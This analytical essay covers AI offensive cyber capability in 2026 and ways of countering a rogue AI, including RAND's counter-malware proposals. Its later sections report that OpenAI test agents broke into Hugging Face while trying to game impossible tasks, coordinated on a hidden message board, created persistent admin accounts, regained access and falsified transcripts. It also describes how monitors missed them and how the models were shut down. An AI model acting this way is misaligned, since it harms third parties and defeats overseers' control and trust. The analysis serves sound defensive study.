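On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had been built for security work, but Anthropic did not train Mythos specially for security, and its skill at finding flaws came with better reasoning about code. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

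The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field already moving quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the model's effects by the economist Thomas Mosk, gives the main figures. Mythos solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before. By May the institute's count was 6 of 10, though with so few runs the difference could be chance.

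AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It imitates a firm that produces commercially sensitive research, follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted entry point. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the network took five months to build, and AI models solved it the first time the institute used it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

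A configuration mistake gave the models more access inside the network at the start than the institute intended, although they had no passwords, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Peter Haigh of the NCSC discussed the result on 1 December in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

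AI models were less successful in tests on real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

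These results support the case for attacking a rogue AI with software, because the attackers could use a similar model themselves. If the AI's servers were no better protected than Zero Energy, a government could easily afford to break in. But a rogue AI would have good reason to monitor its own network, and no run on Zero Energy included a defender who was doing so.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations rather than putting it on general sale. The programme, called Project Glasswing, provided the model for defensive work on the organisations' own software and on open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's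 terms already barred them from all its models.

Mosk treated that exclusion as a natural experiment and used public records of disclosed flaws to compare the launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. The method compares how much each group's disclosures grew, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. For example, if disclosures tripled in the first group and rose by half in the second, the estimated effect would be a doubling.

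By this measure, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures. Each had been publishing 29 flaws a month, and the estimated increase was about 36 a month. Flaws that allow the most damage increased about two and a half times. Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China that were not Glasswing members at launch. It stops in May because some of these firms may have gained access in June.

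| Result for the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |

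The 40 percent figure is much lower than the 120 percent figure, but the two cover different periods. Even measured against the Chinese firms, disclosures were only about 27 percent higher in the first month and 68 percent higher in the second than the February comparison would predict. Most of the growth came later, after the second comparison had ended. The 120 percent figure therefore depends on the Chinese firms being a fair comparison for the whole summer.

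The extra flaws seem to have been new discoveries. Companies reserve an identification number for a flaw before publishing it, and the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. If the firms had been clearing out old reports, the wait should have grown. This isn't conclusive, because a company that finds a flaw itself may reserve the number only when the fix is ready.

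Staff at the average Glasswing firm found about 4 of the published flaws per month before the launch and 32 per month after it. This increase is the most direct sign that Mythos helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Outside researchers, who had no access to the model, also reported roughly three times as many flaws in these firms' products as before. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, so ordinary AI tools may explain part of it. Already active researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift could spread some of the benefit to firms without Mythos, though part of it may have begun before the launch.

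The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described only one finding, of low severity. Curl may have few flaws left to find because it has already been searched so well, which would fit the late part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

### Whether the extra discoveries stopped attacks

Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed down. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the maker shipped a fix. Its records suggest that a slowdown of more than about 13 percent is unlikely. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, with a median of one day between publication and their fix.

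But these measures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. Far more flaws may remain unfixed than the public records show.

The fall in exploitation is easy to misread. Before the launch the thirteen firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month between them, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months:

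$$\frac{6.5}{380} \approx 1.7\%.$$

If disclosures rise to about 830 and attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the exploited share falls to 0.8 percent even though no attacks are prevented. This is roughly what happened. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed noticeably. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

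The comparison with Chinese firms is particularly weak here. In the main period, attackers exploited eight of those firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear late, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month count misses most of the evidence.

Defenders might be getting ahead of attackers even though the number of zero-days has not visibly fallen yet. Attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before April. Glasswing firms disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect.

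The effect of removing flaws also depends on how many are left. Suppose a firm's products contain 10,000 undiscovered flaws and Mythos helps it remove an extra 36 a month. After six months it has removed an extra 216, about 2 percent of the total. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker searching at random would then have about 2 percent fewer usable flaws, a difference no study could detect. An AI defending a much smaller set of programs could remove a larger share of their flaws in the same time.

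Publishing more flaws gave attackers more information. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code grew by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. Yet attackers did not make more use of them in the first three months, perhaps because they can run only a limited number of attacks and choose the most profitable.

Anthropic chose the firms, so they were not a random sample. The Chinese firms are mostly smaller and must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, which affects what they publish and when. Mosk observes only disclosed flaws and can't see whether users installed the fixes.

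### Faster attacks through old openings

Human attackers were using AI for whole intrusions before Mythos existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. People stepped in for a few decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

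A year later such attacks were more common. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs that let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, mainly ARTEX. They ran these programs with cheap open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. O Liberal reports that some attacks made services unavailable or let the attackers into systems.

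The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new and that a typical attacker could already get the tools they used. The differences were in speed, persistence and cost, and prices had fallen a long way by then. According to The Decoder, AISI put the cost of a long attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the open models generally got less far.

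The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, describes familiar weaknesses. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337, of which it judged 80 nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, the misuse of a real account, or a remote access service. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports the review's forecast that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on critical British infrastructure is highly likely by 2028.

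The rise in total attacks is harder to measure. Reuters surveyed 16 security companies, which reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches, according to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*. One company, Sygnia, had to turn clients away. Criminals seemed overloaded too, and one group told Sygnia it was too busy to take a ransom payment. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, and Rapid7 found that minor attacks had risen while severe ones had not. Companies that sell help after a break-in also have a commercial reason to describe a crisis.

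British ministers have made stronger claims on less evidence. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying that November brought more attacks than the previous six months, without explaining what he counted as an attack. Burnham also said that AI appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that month. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not identified the tools involved and that Burnham's claim about AI was not a completed forensic finding.

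Mosk's results are compatible with the NCSC's. Mosk counted attacks made soon after a flaw was disclosed, and the three-month figures cover flaws published no later than June. The NCSC described attacks since September that used familiar weaknesses, which may have been public for years.

### How both sides can gain

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Installing patches late used to be less dangerous because exploits took longer to write. The private group whose records RAND studied needed a median of 22 days. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* now warns that attackers using AI can turn a disclosed flaw into an attack within hours.

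Suppose software makers used to disclose 30 flaws a month in the products an organisation runs, and attackers had a working exploit for each flaw 22 days after its disclosure. AI raises the number of disclosures to 66 a month and cuts the attackers' delay to half a day. The table is in flaw-days. A flaw-day is one flaw left open to a working exploit for one day.

| Time the organisation takes to install a patch | Flaw-days per month of disclosures, before | After |
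|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 0 | 429 |
| 60 days | 1,140 | 3,927 |

The organisation that patches in six hours benefits, because 36 flaws that attackers might have exploited in secret are gone. The one that takes a week is no longer safe from these attacks, and the slowest is more than three times as exposed. The numbers are invented and describe a worst case, since attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws they could. But they show how the same discoveries can help one organisation and harm another that runs identical software.

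In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC called such a divide almost certain, with some systems keeping pace with AI and a large number becoming more vulnerable. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, expects a painful period for companies that can't use AI to defend themselves, followed by a far better situation overall.

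Installing patches within hours risks breaking working systems, which is why the US Navy was slow to patch before Welchia. Some old equipment can't be patched at all. The NCSC has warned of an unprecedented volume of updates and, according to The Record, thinks organisations may have to give up older systems that nobody can secure. Its post of 1 December recommends disconnecting anything that doesn't need the internet before trying to patch the rest within hours.

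An AI on its own servers could follow that advice more easily than most companies, and could test a patch on a spare copy of the system first. An AI on stolen machines might be running on neglected equipment, which tends to have many flaws. Attackers could now search for those flaws at very low cost.

Commentators at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, expect that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from areas where people still contribute, such as insider access and operations that combine computers with physical equipment. Against a rogue AI, those areas would mostly favour humans.

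### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a short time to use the best AI before attackers get something similar. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made this argument in *The Defender's Window* after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He says he asked a publicly available model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in the next hour. He thought many of them were probably not exploitable by themselves. He also expects AI to write more secure code and to make formal verification practical for much more software.

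OpenAI has since expressed more urgency. *The defender's window is closing* describes an automated system that continually searches the company's own software for flaws, then checks and repairs them. An open letter on its website, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, proposes a worldwide effort to strengthen defences while there is time.

OpenAI benefits if people believe this. Brockman's list of steps for defenders includes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a restricted security model, although he says competitors' products could also do the job. The company presents open-weight models, which compete with its own, as the main reason for urgency. It also admits that it underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, which is a reason to doubt its judgement about how long the window will stay open.

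Mosk's results support OpenAI's basic claim, suggesting that firms with early access to a strong model found flaws that attackers were not using. AISI has found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The NCSC expects open models to match the abilities shown on Zero Energy in 2027, according to KBY Technologies. That date is uncertain, since AISI cautions that its earlier measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as the one Mythos made. In July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 for developing working exploits in an American government test, against 57.2 for Mythos.

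Some defenders benefited more than others. Apple and Microsoft had a head start in April, but a hospital with equipment that nobody can patch gained little from it and may have become easier to attack. Buying an AI model would not solve the hospital's problem unless somebody could also act on what the model found.

A rogue AI could be the first to search for software flaws with a new level of ability, in the months before anyone noticed its escape. If its developer then searched the same programs with a copy of the same model, the developer would mostly rediscover flaws that the AI had already fixed. A model from another company would probably find more of the flaws that the AI had missed.

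## Attacking a rogue AI with code: proposals and the incidents of 2026

Even with the best tools for finding flaws, people attacking a rogue AI would need a program that could exploit those flaws on many machines at once. In the RAND Corporation paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers two such programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the AI's machines and use up its computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

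The paper deals only with an extreme case, in which the AI has spread across the world or soon will, and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so he leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and escaped from simulations into real computers. Against a rogue AI, they would act like a pest deliberately introduced into an ecosystem to compete with the dominant species. Vermeer compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the computer has no capacity left. He also compares them to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines,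 except that the vermin's calculations would be useless.

Suppose a server divides its processor time equally among the programs running on it. An AI running alone gets all of that time, but if nine vermin programs start, it gets a tenth. The server's owner loses just as much. If the AI has administrator rights, it can stop the nine programs or give itself priority and get nearly all of the time back.

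The vermin would therefore have to keep changing faster than the AI could remove them. Vermeer lists three requirements:

- They need enough hacking skill to get into new systems, stay there and run programs. Vermeer thinks this would be practical, because nobody would consider using vermin unless AI with such skill already existed. He also assumes that the rogue AI has not already protected its machines against them.
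- They must be able to modify themselves to suit new machines and compete with the AI. Vermeer is unsure about this, because a sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster and wipe them out.
- Ideally, they would contain a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis.

Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional because the AI might find it and use it. The AI would have more trouble doing so if the counter-malware accepted only signed orders, as Wifatch and Hajime did. Without a kill switch, people might defeat the AI and then have to clear self-modifying programs off the world's computers.

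### The hunter/killer AI

The hunter/killer AI would also need the hacking skill to enter new systems and the ability to disrupt, contain or delete an adaptable opponent. It would also have to stay under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter with less independence than the rogue AI might be too weak to beat it, and a second AI supervising the hunter might hold it back further.

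Vermeer calls both weapons "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose ability to act by themselves has been removed or limited. That definition fits poorly with the job he gives them, because a program that enters unfamiliar systems, adapts to a clever opponent and decides what to delete has a great deal of freedom to act.

But the hunter might have much more computing power than a rogue AI, which would probably have to scavenge its own from scattered devices and fight each device's defences. The hunter's owners could run it in whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if extra computing power makes it more capable in practice. The Core War experiments suggest that the hunter could use that power well by rehearsing an attack thousands of times against a copy of the target.

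The hunter's model could also run in a guarded data centre instead of on the infected computers, and send small programs to clean them, much as OpenAI's agents controlled other people's servers in July 2026. Its owners could then switch off the model at any time, which removes part of Vermeer's worry about control. They would still have to remove any small programs left behind, and the arrangement would work only while the internet was working.

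### The alternatives Vermeer rates lower

Vermeer compares these weapons with shutting down the internet and with setting off a series of nuclear explosions in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground.

| Measure | What it would require | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land strongly | Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might retaliate |
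| Stopping the routing of internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the US | The AI might set up new routes through smaller networks |
| Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the US | The AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
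| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Work at hundreds of sites around the world | Traffic would continue over private links and satellites |

The internet measures would only slow the AI's spread or cut its copies off from each other, not delete it. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Vermeer concludes that the two AI weapons, although highly speculative and carrying risks of their own, seem "relatively more likely to be effective" than the other measures, which he thinks would probably fail.

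He also suggests combining the measures, starting with the AI weapons, then restricting the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and using the nuclear pulse only as a last resort. The AI weapons have to come first because a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach anything once the internet is shut down.

### How fast a hunter would have to work

Suppose a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every day, and the hunter then deletes a share $q$ of them. If there are $N$ copies today, the number tomorrow is

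$$2(1-q)N.$$

The number of copies falls only if the hunter deletes more than half of them each day. These figures are invented, but they show how sharply the result changes around that point.

| Share deleted each day | Daily change | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Up 20% | About 237,000 after 30 days |
| 50% | None | Still 1,000 |
| 60% | Down 20% | One left after about 31 days |
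| 75% | Down 50% | One left after about 10 days |
| 90% | Down 80% | One left after about 4 days |

At a 60 percent success rate, the hunter deletes about 6,000 copies to get rid of 1,000, because the AI keeps making more. Each deletion also gives another copy a chance to see how the hunter works. If, after ten days, the AI had learned enough to cut the hunter's success rate to 45 percent, the number of copies would climb from about 107 back to 1,000 in about 23 days.

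Slowing the copying may be easier than improving the hunter. If the AI doubled every week instead of every day, the hunter would only have to delete just over 9 percent of the copies each day. A large AI model might well spread that slowly, since it needs specialised chips and its weights take time to copy. Owners who secured their spare chips would therefore help the hunter even if they never found a copy.

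If someone, or the AI itself, starts a single offline backup after the hunter has shut down, there will be about 1,000 copies again in ten days. A hunter would therefore have to keep running long after the last known copy was gone, whereas Welchia was set to stop when the computer's clock reached 2004. The longer the hunter runs, the more time the rogue AI has to study it, and the longer people must keep the hunter under control.

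### Evidence that an AI could copy itself

Vermeer takes the idea of worldwide spread from earlier work, including *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published through METR in 2024. In such scenarios, an AI copies itself over the internet to computers around the world, and the copies coordinate. Nobody has measured how fast this would happen, so the daily doubling in the example could be far too fast.

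The most detailed public evidence about real agents comes from July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. The agents did several things a self-copying AI would need to do. According to OpenAI, they found passwords and other credentials on the public internet, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and installed a small program there that checked for new orders every five seconds. They also created administrator accounts inside OpenAI that could outlast the agents.

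The agents did not copy their own weights to other computers, which would have been the hardest part. The program on Hugging Face's servers only ran commands sent by models running on OpenAI's computers. The largest file mentioned in OpenAI's account of the break-in was 731 megabytes, and the weights of a large model can be several hundred times bigger.

An idea spread among the agents without any copying of weights. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took that store offline on 5 July and restarted its security tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave notes. OpenAI points out that these agents had been in training while the first notes existed. They may have learned the habit then. If so, clearing the servers could not have removed it.

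### Knowing whom to attack

People can't aim a hunter at an AI until they know an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran on this problem in 2025. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest researchers, took part in four two-hour sessions. They played senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president.

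At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
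- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

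In the second half, set a week later, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and were spreading worldwide. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a way to capture a version of the AI and study it quickly, which would also be the first step in building a hunter. Smith and colleagues report that the participants expected to need help from AI companies because most of the experts work there.

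The participants' pessimism is not evidence that an AI would spread widely, because the organisers wrote the scenario with the AI already widespread. The organisers also gave out the answer after a week, whereas people in the Hugging Face case had to find it themselves.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. Its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

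METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on what the agents did. Its three investigators, including Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the 2024 analysis, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a message board that another agent had set up and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

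Many of those agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. METR's explanation is probably better, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning. The agents were not trying to survive or to harm Hugging Face in either account. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

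The message board supports the argument that an AI would capture a weapon and learn from it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Another found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and agents in separate tests used the same method. If one copy of a rogue AI survived a hunter's attack and could still send messages, hundreds of other copies might soon know how the attack worked.

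Removing the leading agent might not have stopped the work either. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that agent had taken over from the one that started the board. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. A rogue AI that behaved this way could use a few copies to test a hunter and lose little.

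However, the agents depended on a few shared channels that the owners of the computers controlled. OpenAI closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The program on Hugging Face's servers received its orders through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, so the company could have blocked that channel, or perhaps changed the orders, as police forces have done with other malware. Its disclosure does not mention either step.

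### Who noticed, and what ended it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the internal software store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised them that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the store and it failed. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found the agents' administrator account, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

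Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know at the time how important the agents' messages were.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, through a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The agents first ran commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July and had administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the attack "earlier this week", so detection took between two and four days. The company now ensures that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the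 weekend caused part of the delay.

By then many of the agents had already stopped. METR found that a large share of two batches of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of the 13th. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. This closed the agents' way back in, but it is unclear how much of the attack was still going on.

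| Episode | Who noticed | Time until they noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control OpenAI's software store, from 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring | One day, but the test continued until a second alert on 5 July | Took the store offline and revoked credentials |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | Two to four days | Fixed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
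| Agents take control of a group of servers at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | The same day | Stopped the tests, removed accounts, blocked network access and shut down the models |

While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face the next day to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that the company had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. The exchange connected the attack with OpenAI nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

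Until then, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model it used or who was running it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Participants in RAND's exercise had faced nearly the same problem. In the real case, two cooperative companies compared their records, but a government could not count on such cooperation if the AI had come from a rival country.

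OpenAI then shut down its models in stages. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut test programs off from the outside network. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. Its staff locked the weights in restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

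No one is known to have used counter-code in any of these episodes. People ended them by revoking access, isolating machines, rebuilding servers and shutting down models.

### What the defenders' own AI did

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions and understand the attack. The agents worked out the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

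Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. GLM-5.2 had scored far below Claude Mythos Preview in the American government test of exploit writing. A weaker model could therefore analyse what stronger ones had done, though it was reading a finished log and did not have to stop an attack by them.

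Anyone using a commercial model to hunt a rogue AI could run into the same obstacle. A government that planned to do this would have to arrange access beforehand to a version without those safeguards. That version would also be more dangerous if the rogue AI stole or misled it.

The investigators' records were not completely reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, making it appear that they had run a different command, though all the cases it saw were small. Its investigators had also used AI agents to read most of the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Anyone relying on such records to count the remaining copies of a rogue AI could easily miss some.

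### Incidents at other companies

Agents from developers other than OpenAI have also done this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April.

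At least three months therefore passed between the first of those tests and the public disclosure, though Anthropic may have noticed the problem before disclosing it. But Hugging Face announced its intrusion within a week, and organisations can't change their passwords or check their machines in response to an attack they don't know about.

METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the July attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last such warning.

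### If the agents had been running somewhere else

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its computers. The AI in RAND's scenario is much harder to stop because it has spread to machines all over the world, and no single owner can switch it off.

Hugging Face is a better guide to that situation, since it had no control over the models attacking it. It could only remove the agents from its own machines and keep them out. If a rogue AI were running on thousands of stolen computers, each owner would have to do the same work, and many would lack the staff or not know they had a problem. A hunter would be most useful on those owners' machines, but it would also be most likely to cause damage there, because nobody would be checking what it deleted.

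A counterattack by Hugging Face might have hit a bystander, because the agents sent some of their traffic through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. There is no sign that anyone tried planting text of the kind Mantis uses.

OpenAI had every advantage an owner has, but it did not remove everything at the first attempt. On 19 July, agents from a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the main model's family still running, six days after it had reported all of them shut down. In the deletion example, one surviving copy would have become 64 in those six days.
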